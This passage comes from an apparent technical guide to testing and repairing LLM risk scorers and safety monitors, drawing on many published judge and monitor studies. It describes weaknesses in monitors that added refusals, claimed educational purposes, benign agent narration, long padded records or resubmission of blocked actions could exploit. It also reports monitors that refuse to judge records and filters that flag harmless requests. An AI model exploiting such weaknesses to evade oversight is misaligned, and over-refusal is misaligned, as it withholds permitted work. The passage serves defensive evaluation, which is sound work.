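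The study is therefore partly circular, because a judge gets credit even for sharing mistakes common to language models. Scores from Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.93, higher than any judge's correlation with the reference scores. Judges' errors were also correlated, at up to 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which helps explain why the best averages combined judges from different providers. The same reason in the rationales of two models from one family is therefore not two independent pieces of evidence.

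Only 45 of the study's 2,904 records had a reference score of 10, at the dangerous end of the scale, because it is hard to insert a catastrophe believably. The main measure is also how well each judge orders records by severity, so the results don't show how many harmless sessions a judge would flag at a given threshold.

### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

The reasoning behind correct alarms needs checking as carefully as the reasoning behind false ones, because a scorer can reach the right verdict without finding the fault. Li and colleagues tested for this in LLM judges choosing the better of two answers, using 245 hard pairs, each of which at least one judge had got wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its rationale identified the relevant error or point of comparison 83% of the time, compared with 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A scorer like Flash may do well on a test set for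 reasons that won't hold elsewhere.

A model's verdicts can improve while its reasons get worse. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether an image and text are harmful in combination. They split each rationale into small factual claims and had a verifier check each one against the image. On one set of memes, a more elaborate reasoning procedure raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.5% to 72.6%, but the share of claims that the image supported fell from 69.1% to 59.1%.

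The same study offers three useful codes for rationales that describe the image correctly but misjudge it. Over-flagging is attributing harm to harmless content, and under-flagging is missing a real harm. Misattribution is a correct verdict of "harmful" with a rationale that names the wrong target or the wrong kind of harm.

*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* concludes that models invent harm more often than they overlook it. That finding is uncertain, because low scores on the relevant plot are bad according to the text but better according to the caption. The models are also fairly old, and a risk scorer reading agent records may have different weaknesses. But developers can easily check for misattribution in any test set where they know what the violation was.

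### Whether the stated reason caused the score

The coding procedure counts what a scorer writes, which may differ from what determined its score. Experiments support Clegg and colleagues' warning that judges often write rationales to fit a verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether judges mention a planted influence. Six models each judged 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, choosing the better text in each pair and giving a reason. The researchers attached an invented label to each text, such as a date of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other, and then swapped the labels. The shift in the table is the resulting change in how often the judge chose the first text.

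| Judge | Texts | Labels | Shift (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | New or old | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | New or old | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | New or old | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Factual answers | Black or white author | 0 | 25% |

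Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story far more often when it had the newer date, but none of its rationales mentioned the date, so someone coding them would not have found the cause. The last two rows show the opposite error. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in almost half of its rationales, although swapping that label hardly changed its choices overall. The shift is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. How often rationales mention a factor is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it affects the choices.

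*The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study that used the same method, reports that the rationales instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. In a risk scorer, a phrase such as "potential for serious harm" could likewise hide an unstated cause. This is one reason to give vague phrases their own code rather than guess the cause.

Explanations can also change when the verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open-weight models to compare pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, but the labels attributed one to older summarising software. When misleading labels left the verdict unchanged, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations used language that fitted the labels. For three of the other models, the share was at most about 10%.

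Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to believe. By the paper's formula, a change of 0.75 means that the numerical representations of the two explanations had a cosine similarity of −0.5. They would have pointed in largely opposite directions, which would be odd for two explanations of the same choice between the same texts. The study also has no confidence intervals, so it is better evidence that explanations can follow a label than of how much they do.

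The written reasoning can still affect the result. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained their reasoning before the verdict with judges that gave only a verdict. Without the explanation, the weaker Qwen3-30B's consistency on hard comparisons worsened by 52%, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly.

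Apollo Research found a similar pattern when it switched off the judges' built-in thinking, the reasoning that some models produce before their visible answer. Spearman correlations fell by about 0.06 to 0.09 for the small models but hardly changed for the best ones. Every judge still had to write a detailed structured rationale, which Apollo suggests may already have provided most of the benefit.

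Reasoning seems to matter even less once a model has been trained for the task. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) trained the same base model either to reason first or to give its verdict directly, and the two versions did equally well. Either the benchmarks were too easy for reasoning to help, or safety classifiers don't need it. In both cases, a scorer could base its verdicts on features of the text that are missing from its rationale.

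Apollo Research found that longer rationales don't go with better scores. Rationale length had a correlation of 0.11 with how well a judge ordered the records and −0.08 with its average error. If each judge counts as one data point, sixteen judges are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since the 95% interval around 0.11 runs from about −0.41 to 0.57. The study also compared different judges, so it doesn't test whether one judge's long rationales are better than its short ones.

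The position of the score in the output is more useful, because a language model writes in order and nothing after the score can have affected it. In the first version of its study, Apollo Research found that judges typically committed to a score 60% to 80% of the way through their output. (The later version leaves out this analysis.) The last 20% to 40% of such an output can therefore only justify a score the judge has already given.

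Whoever prepares the rationales for coding should mark where the score first appears before removing it, so that the coders can count the reasons before and after it separately. If "dangerous topic" appears mostly after the score, it can't explain Scorer A's ceiling. If it appears mostly before, it may have contributed, but the model may already have been likely to give a 10 before it mentioned the topic. This is especially hard to rule out for models with built-in thinking, which can reach a score before the visible rationale begins.

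## Changing the input to test what drives the score

The rationales suggest that Scorer A responds to dangerous topics, but they can't show that the topic causes the high scores. A developer can test this by changing only one feature of a case and scoring both versions. The same method can test other commonly suspected causes.

| Suspicion | Change | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
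|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer rates the request | Keep the request and replace a harmful response with a refusal | The score stays high | The score drops to that of a refusal on a harmless topic |
| The scorer rates the tone | Keep the content and add an apology, a disclaimer or an alarming remark | The score moves | The score stays the same |
| Length alone raises the score | Add harmless steps to both records of a matched pair | The good record's score rises | The good record's score stays the same |
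| The scorer relies on the agent's narration | Remove the narration from good and bad records alike | AUC falls | AUC stays the same |
| The scorer reacts to the wording of its policy | Reword the policy without changing its meaning | Scores change | Scores stay the same |

A test of whether a score stays the same has to allow for random variation, because a language model can score the same input differently on two runs. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a safety policy and found that 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed. But 6.8% changed when they reran the identical prompt, so the rewording had little measurable effect. For Gemini 3 Flash, only 1.1% of verdicts changed on an identical rerun, and rewording the policy added 7.6 percentage points to that. A developer should therefore score the unchanged cases at least three times before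 testing any change.

A ceiling can also hide an effect, because adding an alarming remark to a record can't raise its score if the score is already 10. Tests of features that might raise the score should use low-scoring records, and tests of features that might lower it should use high-scoring ones.

A scorer that gives every case a 10 will pass any test that requires the score to stay the same. The test set therefore also needs changes that should move the score, such as the meaning-changing edits in *Judge Reliability Harness*.

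### Keeping the request and swapping the response

To test whether Scorer A rates the topic rather than the response, the developer collects 50 requests on dangerous topics and pairs each with two responses, one that gives working instructions and one that is a short refusal. The developer then pairs the same refusal with 50 harmless requests. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Request | Response | Mean score |
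|---|---|---|
| Dangerous topic | Working instructions | 9.4 |
| Dangerous topic | Short refusal | 9.2 |
| Harmless topic | The same short refusal | 7.5 |

Replacing the instructions with a refusal lowers the score by 0.2 points, while replacing the dangerous request with a harmless one lowers it by 1.7. If the differences within the 50 pairs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the 0.2 is 1/√50 ≈ 0.14, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5. Even the upper end is far below 1.7, so the topic affects the score much more than the response does. The suspicion would have been wrong if refusals on dangerous topics had averaged about 7.5, and an average of 8.4 would have meant that both the topic and the response matter.

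This result is a fault only if the scorer is supposed to judge responses. If it is a filter that screens requests before the model answers, its score should depend on the request.

The same swap works on agent records, with an acceptable action in place of the harmful one.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language test of seven safety judges, suggests that the form of a request can lead judges to flag safe responses. The median judge flagged 42% of safe responses when the request used one kind of text manipulation and 32% when it used another. One judge, PolyGuard, flagged nearly all safe responses to several role-playing requests. Pairing the same responses with plainly worded requests would show how many of these false alarms the manipulation caused.

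### Rating the scenario instead of the outcome

Test sets often mix scenarios, such as payments, file deletions and password resets, and some scenarios have more bad outcomes than others. A scorer whose scores depend only on the scenario can then get a good AUC. Suppose 80 of 100 records from scenario X are bad, compared with 20 of 100 from scenario Y. The scorer gives every X record a 9 and every Y record a 2.

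| Bad outcome from | Good outcome from | Pairs | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | The bad one |
| X | X | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | Tie |
| Y | Y | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | Tie |
| Y | X | 20 × 20 = 400 | The good one |

Over all 10,000 pairs,

AUC = (6,400 + ½ × 3,200) / 10,000 = 0.80.

Within each of the two scenarios, the good and bad outcomes in every pair get the same score, so the AUC is 0.50. The pooled AUC is high because 68% of the pairs compare records from different scenarios, and the bad outcome scores higher in 94% of those pairs.

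These scores still carry some information. Reviewers who open only records from scenario X will find bad outcomes 80% of the time, compared with 50% for records picked at random. But they could do equally well with only a list of scenarios. A gate at 9 would block all of X, including its 20 good records, and let through the 20 bad records in Y. The pooled AUC also depends on the share of bad records in each scenario. If that share were half in each, the same scores would have an AUC of 0.50.

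A developer can check whether a scorer's apparent separation comes from differences between scenarios by computing the AUC within each scenario and averaging the results, as *hacktrace* does for programming problems. When some scenarios have only a few records, weighting each scenario by its number of pairs gives a steadier average than weighting them equally. If the average is well below the pooled AUC, much of the apparent separation comes from differences between scenarios. The developer can then test this directly by swapping a good action for a bad one within a single scenario.

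*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a similar pattern in a study of response quality, not safety. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but at only 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores. Much of the agreement came from prompts on which all four responses were good or all four were poor.

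Ties made it even harder to choose between responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16%. Using GPT-5's scores to pick the best of the four responses achieved only 21% of the improvement over random selection that a perfect judge would have.

When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses, which were easy to tell apart from the rest, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82. The judge was no better at comparing the original responses, so the higher correlation hid that weakness.

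| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Every judge did worse at distinguishing between responses to the same prompt, but GPT-5.2 still did fairly well. A risk scorer's performance could drop less than this, because a harmful and a harmless response to the same request may differ more than two decent answers to an ordinary question. It could also drop more, because the only difference may be one wrong digit in a payment.

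### Keeping the content and changing the tone

Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a request, so a judge might treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this on 11 models released in 2024 or earlier. They showed each judge two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer, where the correct answer was always a tie.

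GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the copy with the apology. Its net preference, the share of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the share it lost, was 97 percentage points. GPT-4o's was 83 points. Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference.

These figures exaggerate how much an apology matters in practice, because the judge had nothing else to base its choice on. In a more realistic test, the two answers came from different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added apologies to only one model's answers. This raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 13 with GPT-4o. The judges that agreed most with people were not necessarily the least affected by such additions, so a scorer with a good AUC still needs this test.

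Most risk scorers rate one output at a time. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test closer to that use. The researchers added fixed sentences before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, leaving the replies themselves unchanged. Eight judges, one of them a simple keyword filter, then labelled each version safe or unsafe.

The table shows how often two of these additions made a judge label a harmful reply safe after correctly labeling the original unsafe. The last column shows how often a judge gave different labels to the same text across three runs.

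| Judge | Brief refusal added | Educational purpose claimed | Inconsistent on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

With the general prompt, GPT-4o-mini changed 58 verdicts from unsafe to safe after the added refusal and only 2 in the other direction. Random variation would have split the changes more evenly. Taking the majority of three runs hardly reduced the error rate, which was still 18.2%. DeepSeek-Chat's changes were no more frequent than its ordinary inconsistency, so they are not evidence that tone affected its verdicts.

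The first two rows use the same model, so the large difference between them comes from the prompt. The general prompt told the judge to ignore tone and to count a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe, but it still worked much less well than a shorter prompt that asked only whether the reply contained specific, usable harmful content.

Each addition in the table makes a claim about the reply as well as changing the tone. Additions that only expressed caution or disapproval had a much smaller effect, changing 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini with the general prompt and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4. Some improved the results. For example, adding a moralising remark at the end led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 harmful replies it had missed.

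The results on refusals are more relevant to someone investigating a ceiling. Zhou and colleagues made refusals sound dangerous in three ways, and none changed more than 2.3% of any language model's correct verdicts. Alarming wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain many of these models' false alarms on refusals. It could still have shifted their assessments without changing the verdict, as when a risk score rises from 2 to 6 but stays below the threshold. A developer whose scorer gives numbers can check for this by comparing the scores before and after the wording changes.

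The study used small or mid-sized models as general-purpose judges, so its error rates may not apply to stronger ones. Two people checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as mistakes by the judge. In the other 10, the original dataset had wrongly labelled the replies as refusals.

### Separating harmful content from a suspicious form

A scorer may also learn to flag requests that look like jailbreaks, whether or not they are harmful. Testing this requires harmful and harmless requests, each in both plain and jailbreak form.

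| | Plain form | Jailbreak form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | False alarms in ordinary use | Response to the form alone |
| Harmful request | Basic detection | Detection despite the disguise |

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) built the BELLS benchmark this way in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, with borderline requests as a third level of harm. In January and February 2025, they ran it on specialised safety filters and on general-purpose models that they asked to classify each request as harmful or benign.

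One of the filters, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of the harmful requests in jailbreak form but almost none of the plain ones. (The paper's main table reverses these figures, but its results by type of harm indicate that the columns are swapped.) The team's blog post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that most of the specialised systems flagged every question placed in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

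The benchmark's overall score doesn't penalise this behaviour. It is

BELLS score = ¼ × detection in jailbreak form + ¼ × detection in plain form + ½ × (1 − false positive rate),

where the false positive rate covers only harmless requests in plain form. A filter that flagged every jailbreak and nothing else would get ¼ + 0 + ½ = 0.75 without distinguishing harmful from harmless requests at all. LLM Guard got 0.70 and GPT-4 got 0.93. Mariaccia and colleagues left out harmless requests in jailbreak form because they consider the right answer ambiguous. That is reasonable, since an operator may want to know about any attempted jailbreak. But a developer who wants to know what drives the score needs those cases most.

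*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to this benchmark, does include harmless requests in jailbreak form. It labelled them as benign and tested newer systems. The median false positive rate on these requests was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful requests in jailbreak form but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones.

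Newer general-purpose models raised fewer false alarms but usually caught no more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 25.6% of the harmless requests in jailbreak form and Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4%, while both caught about 77% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4's false positive rate was 3.4 percentage points lower than GPT-5.2's, but its detection rate was also 4.1 points lower.

The small model Ministral 3B shows how a jailbreak form can reduce separation from both sides.

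| Form of the request | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| Jailbreak | 74.4% | 29.3% |

The two rows come from different sets of requests, some of them from outside sources, so the form may not account for the whole difference. A developer can avoid this problem by putting the same requests into both forms.

### Adding harmless length

Long agent records could raise suspicion because they contain more material, or they could make a violation harder to find among routine steps. Either effect narrows the score gap, so the developer needs to look at the good and bad records separately to tell which is happening. If adding harmless steps raises the good record's score, the scorer is treating length or the added steps as suspicious. If adding them lowers the bad record's score, the scorer is probably missing the violation.

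*Paranoid Monitors*, a 2026 workshop paper from Carnegie Mellon University, tested seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, on long records of an agent making bank transfers. Each bad record contained one of four kinds of payment violation, and its matched good record either lacked the violation or had the correct details. The researchers padded the records with harmless email and file searches and sorted the records into six length bands, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They also varied whether the violation came at the beginning, middle or end. Each model rated every record from 1 to 5.

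With an ordinary monitoring prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated good from bad reasonably well on shorter records, but its score gap fell to nearly zero above 50,000 tokens. The gap fell most steeply for two kinds of violation, including one whose evidence was spread over several actions. For the other two, the gap was small at every length, so length can't be the whole explanation.

The monitors also refused to judge some records. In tests of one kind of violation, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every record up to 40,000 tokens long and 80% to 87% of the longer ones. The researchers think it mistook the request to judge an offence for a request to help with one. If refusals receive a default score, they could look like an effect of length.

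The researchers then split the work between two model calls. The first read the whole record and extracted the relevant facts in neutral terms, and the second assigned the score from those facts alone. Above 50,000 tokens, the split raised Sonnet 4.5's score gap to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. It also prevented the refusals, although the neutral summary sometimes made a harmful pattern look innocent. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations.

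The experiment doesn't clearly show that extracting the facts before judging them caused the recovery. The researchers wrote a different extraction prompt for each kind of violation, and each one specified what to look for. The ordinary prompt included only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. Three of the four extraction prompts also required a pass or fail, and the scoring prompt tied a pass to a score of 1 and a fail to a 4 or 5, so with those three prompts much of the judging happened during extraction.

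The ordinary prompt may also have made the violations harder for the monitor to detect. It included a statement that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, although some of the violations were payments that broke the user's instructions. A fairer comparison would give the one-step monitor the same description of the violation as the two-step monitor. If the two-step monitor still did better, the benefit would more likely come from splitting the task into two steps.

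The length bands have a similar problem because they contain different records. For one kind of violation, added material made up only about 6% of the longest records, so most of their length was original. A cleaner test would score a single matched pair at its original length, then rescore it while adding more and more harmless steps to both records.

All the records come from one synthetic task, so the 50,000-token mark is not a general limit. METR's monitors separated the long records in MALT well, but they processed those records in chunks. The result is a good reason to report AUC by record length, with matched pairs in every length band.

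### Removing the agent's narration

Agents often explain their actions as they work, and a scorer may rely on those explanations more than on the actions themselves. To test this, the developer removes the explanations from all the records, good and bad, and recalculates AUC.

A large fall in AUC, such as the drop to 0.62 that Belenky and colleagues found for their small network, shows that separation depends on the narration. Narration can contain real evidence, such as an agent's stated plan to do badly on purpose, so this dependence isn't always a fault. But the scorer may fail if an agent stops explaining itself or describes its actions misleadingly.

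The developer learns more by replacing the agent's narration than by removing it. The developer gives a bad record a bland account of routine work and a good record an account full of worries about permission and risk, and leaves the actions in both unchanged. If the bad record's score falls and the good record's rises, the scorer is rating the agent's description. If neither score changes, it is rating the actions. The good record's new narration must not state an intention to do harm, because a scorer could reasonably count that as evidence.

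### Rewording the scorer's instructions

A developer can also change the safety policy in the scorer's prompt while keeping the record the same. Weng and colleagues reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators confirmed, and separately replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. Verdicts should stay the same after the rewording and move towards "safe" under the lenient policy.

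The judges passed the second part. Switching to the lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. The rewording had a smaller but real effect on three of the four small models in the main test. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy was enough to change up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond ordinary inconsistency. The meaningful change had a much larger effect in these figures, although Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones.

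GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, changed its verdict no more often after a rewording than when it read the identical prompt again. Of all its changed verdicts, 31% were on clear cases after a rewording that kept the meaning. The study counts these as failures to follow the policy consistently, but they may just be ordinary variation between runs. Two runs on the same record disagreed 6.3% of the time, so an agent that resubmits an action the gate blocked might sometimes get it through.

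## Repairing a scorer that does not separate

A repair helps only if it fits the fault, and some of the easiest repairs can't improve separation at all.

| Fault | Repair to try | Limit of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| All scores are too high or too low | Move the threshold or rescale the scores | Leaves the order unchanged |
| Scores are too high in some scenarios only | Rescale each scenario separately | Leaves the order within each scenario unchanged |
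| The scorer skips evidence or answers the wrong question | Change the prompt | Works only if the model can recognise the difference |
| Many printed scores tie | Use the expected score | Needs the model's token probabilities |
| Records look equally bad when read alone | Compare them side by side | Gives an order but no fixed level |
| One model makes errors that others don't | Average models from different developers | Leaves the errors they share |

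### The limits of rescaling

Rescaling the scores can't change AUC if the rescaling is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher score always becomes a higher number. AUC depends only on whether each pair of one good and one bad outcome is in the right order, in the wrong order or tied, and such a rescaling leaves every pair as it was. Moving the threshold can't change AUC either, because AUC doesn't depend on any threshold.

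The same is true of a team that can review only a fixed number of records. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge* that every strictly increasing transformation of the scores selects the same records for review. The team reads the same records if it doubles the scores, takes their logarithms or subtracts three points.

Isotonic regression is a more flexible kind of rescaling. It uses labelled cases to convert each score into an estimated chance of a bad outcome, and it never gives a higher score a lower estimate. For the two invented scorers, the estimate is the share of bad outcomes at each score.

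| Original score | Scorer A: bad outcomes | Scorer B: bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 of 90 (56%) | 70 of 75 (93%) |
| 9 | 35 of 70 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| 8 | 10 of 25 (40%) | 5 of 75 (7%) |
| 7 | 5 of 15 (33%) | No cases |

The new numbers show the risk more accurately. A 10 from Scorer A looked like maximum danger, but it now means a 56% chance of a bad outcome on a test set where half the cases are bad. In traffic where 0.1% of records are bad, the same 10 would mean a chance of about 0.12%, compared with 1.4% for a 10 from Scorer B. Scorer A's AUC is still 0.569, and no formula that uses only its printed score can raise it on these cases, because the share of bad outcomes already rises with every step up in score.

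If a higher score has a smaller share of bad outcomes than the score just below it, isotonic regression merges the two. Merging them can raise AUC slightly on the cases used for fitting, because some pairs in the wrong order become ties, but it adds no information about any record.

Quantile matching works from the distribution of scores. It replaces each score with the human score at the same percentile:

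new score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(old score)),

where F_J(x) is the share of the scorer's scores at or below x and F_H is the same for human scores. Suppose human reviewers gave a 2 to 20% of the 200 test cases, a 5 to 35% and a 9 to 45%. Scorer A's 7s and 8s together make up 20% of its scores, so both become 2. Its 9s become 5 and its 10s become 9. The distribution now matches the human one exactly, and a plot of all 200 scores would look healthy. Yet the 40 good outcomes that had the top score still have it, along with the same 50 bad ones.

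Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested 17 such corrections on five sets of human quality ratings. Quantile matching reduced the median error on held-out cases by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The median Spearman correlation with the human ratings, pooled across methods, was 0.494 both before and after correction. Stopping after 200 labelled examples typically left the error only 5% to 6% above the lowest that a run reached.

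Rescaling is a good repair for an offset, particularly when several teams share one threshold or when a certain score triggers a page to someone at night. Anyone who rescales scores should also publish the raw results. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used isotonic regression to fit a panel of models to medical experts' scores, and reported the raw results too.

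Rescaling can change the order of the records if different scenarios get different corrections, because the correction then depends on more than the score. In the earlier example, one matched pair scored 3 (bad) and 2 (good), and the other scored 9 (bad) and 8 (good). If the higher pair consists of bank transfers and the scorer rates all transfers six points too high, subtracting six from transfers raises the AUC over the four records from 0.75 to 1. Subasic and colleagues likewise recommend a separate correction for each task. Separate corrections can't help a scorer that rates only the scenario.

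### Apollo Research's experiments on the prompt

A new prompt can change both the level and the order of the scores. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) tested which parts of a prompt affect each. The study began with a prompt of about 281 lines, divided into 15 parts, and used it to score 1,094 coding-agent records with GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The records covered the same five kinds of failure as Apollo's comparison of 16 judges, and a pipeline of language models again produced the reference scores. With the full prompt, the average error was 0.975 points on the ten-point scale and the average Spearman correlation was 0.827.

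The researchers then removed parts of the prompt and scored the records again, with the models' built-in thinking switched off.

| Removed from the prompt | Change in mean error | Change in Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Written step-by-step reasoning | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Rubric describing each score | +0.084 | +0.003 |
| Worked example | +0.045 | +0.007 |
| Definition of the failure | −0.008 | +0.002 |
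| Lists of acceptable and unacceptable cases | −0.028 | +0.005 |
| Nearly everything except the reasoning steps | +0.471 | −0.021 |

Apollo Research puts the noise at about 0.04 for the error and 0.05 for the correlation. Removing the rubric therefore made the scores less accurate but did not measurably affect how well they ordered the records. When the rubric, the example, the definition and most other guidance were all removed, the models still ordered the records about as well as before, although their scores were half a point further from the reference. Only removing the written reasoning clearly made the order worse.

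A better rubric is a sensible repair for a scorer with an offset. It can also help when the offset causes a ceiling, because lowering every score may bring the good outcomes below the maximum and reveal an order that the cap had hidden. But if the scorer would rate good and bad outcomes as equally risky even without the cap, a new rubric will probably lower both groups' scores together. A developer can distinguish these cases by plotting both groups again after the change and checking whether more good outcomes than bad ones have dropped below the top score.

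The study doesn't test this directly, since its scorers had no severe ceiling and already ordered the records well. Apollo Research also acknowledges a circularity in the study. The pipeline used the rubric to set the reference scores, so a scorer without the rubric was bound to differ from them. The 0.084 may therefore partly measure agreement with that rubric rather than accuracy more broadly. Circularity is less likely to explain the unchanged order, because reference scores based on the rubric should, if anything, favour the scorer that has it.

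The written reasoning followed a set procedure. With the prompt for leaked credentials, for instance, the model had to go through the record message by message, quote each relevant passage, state whether the agent or the user produced it, and note where the credential ended up. It gave a score only after these steps. The two-step monitor in *Paranoid Monitors* also collected facts before judging, but it used two separate model calls.

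Built-in thinking can replace much of this procedure. Apollo Research compared the full prompt with a version that left out the procedure but kept an example without reasoning. Leaving it out raised the error by 0.330 points without built-in thinking and by 0.062 with a high level of thinking. When the prompt included the procedure, extra thinking didn't reduce the error. Adding reasoning steps is therefore most promising when the scorer's model doesn't think first and currently returns only a number.

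Scorer A's scores depend on whether the topic is dangerous, so a longer explanation of the topic's dangers won't help. A better prompt would tell it to quote the step that a reader could carry out, and to give a low score if there is none. This is worth trying because a shorter prompt for GPT-4o-mini, limited to usable harmful content, worked much better than a general one. The new prompt will fail if the model can't recognise a working step, in which case the developer needs a stronger model.

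### Using the expected score

If a scorer produces many ties, the probability-weighted mean described earlier may break some of them. This expected score is

s = Σ k·p(k),

where k runs over the allowed scores and p(k) is the probability the model gives to each. If the model also gives some probability to other text, the developer divides each p(k) by their total so that they add up to 1.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 settings. The table gives their results for judges that scored one response at a time on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better. Accuracy is the share of pairs the judge ranked correctly, with ties counting as half.

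| Judge | Written reasoning first | All pairs: likeliest score | All pairs: expected score | Safety pairs: likeliest score | Safety pairs: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% | 76.2% | 73.0% |

Over all pairs, the gain from using the expected score is 4 to 7 points without written reasoning and 2 to 3 points with it. The gain is smaller in every case on the safety pairs, which are closest to a risk scorer's work, and for Llama with written reasoning the expected score was about 3 points worse. The smaller gain with written reasoning fits the narrower spread of score probabilities described earlier.

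A more recent study, *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), found similar results with six small open-weight judges of summaries, dialogue, translations and other text. In most of the runs that allowed a comparison, the expected score agreed better with human ratings than the most likely score did. The study did not test risk scoring, and its judges are far smaller than the models a developer would probably use for a gate.

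These results differ from Apollo Research's, where written reasoning improved the ranking. The tasks also differ, since an explanation may help little in comparing two short answers, whereas finding one unauthorised command in a long agent record requires a search. The models were different too, and Apollo didn't test expected scores. The practical course is to compare the printed score after reasoning with the expected score without reasoning on the same labelled records.

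The expected score can improve Scorer A only modestly. Its AUC consists of 0.3975 from pairs in the right order and half of the 0.3425 from ties. If the expected score broke those ties correctly 70% of the time, roughly the rate that Wang, Zhang and Choi found, and left the other pairs alone, the result would be

0.3975 + 0.70 × 0.3425 ≈ 0.64.

Even breaking every tie correctly would give only 0.74.

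The calculation needs token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. Others return only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a scale of 1 to 10 but may cut off much of a scale of 1 to 100. Some models write 10 as two tokens, a 1 followed by a 0, so the probability of the first token combines the probabilities of the safest and most dangerous scores. A scale of 0 to 9 avoids this. Rounding the result to a whole number loses most of the benefit. For GPT-4o without written reasoning, rounding reduced accuracy over all pairs from 88.0% to 85.2%.

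A yes-or-no monitor can also produce an expected score. The developer divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which gives a continuous score instead of a single verdict. Gulati and Wunder used this score as their baseline for finding wrong answers to mathematics problems. They then trained a probe on the same models' internal activity at the point where the model gives its verdict. If a team could review 5% of the answers, the probe caught a larger share of the errors than the baseline in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points.

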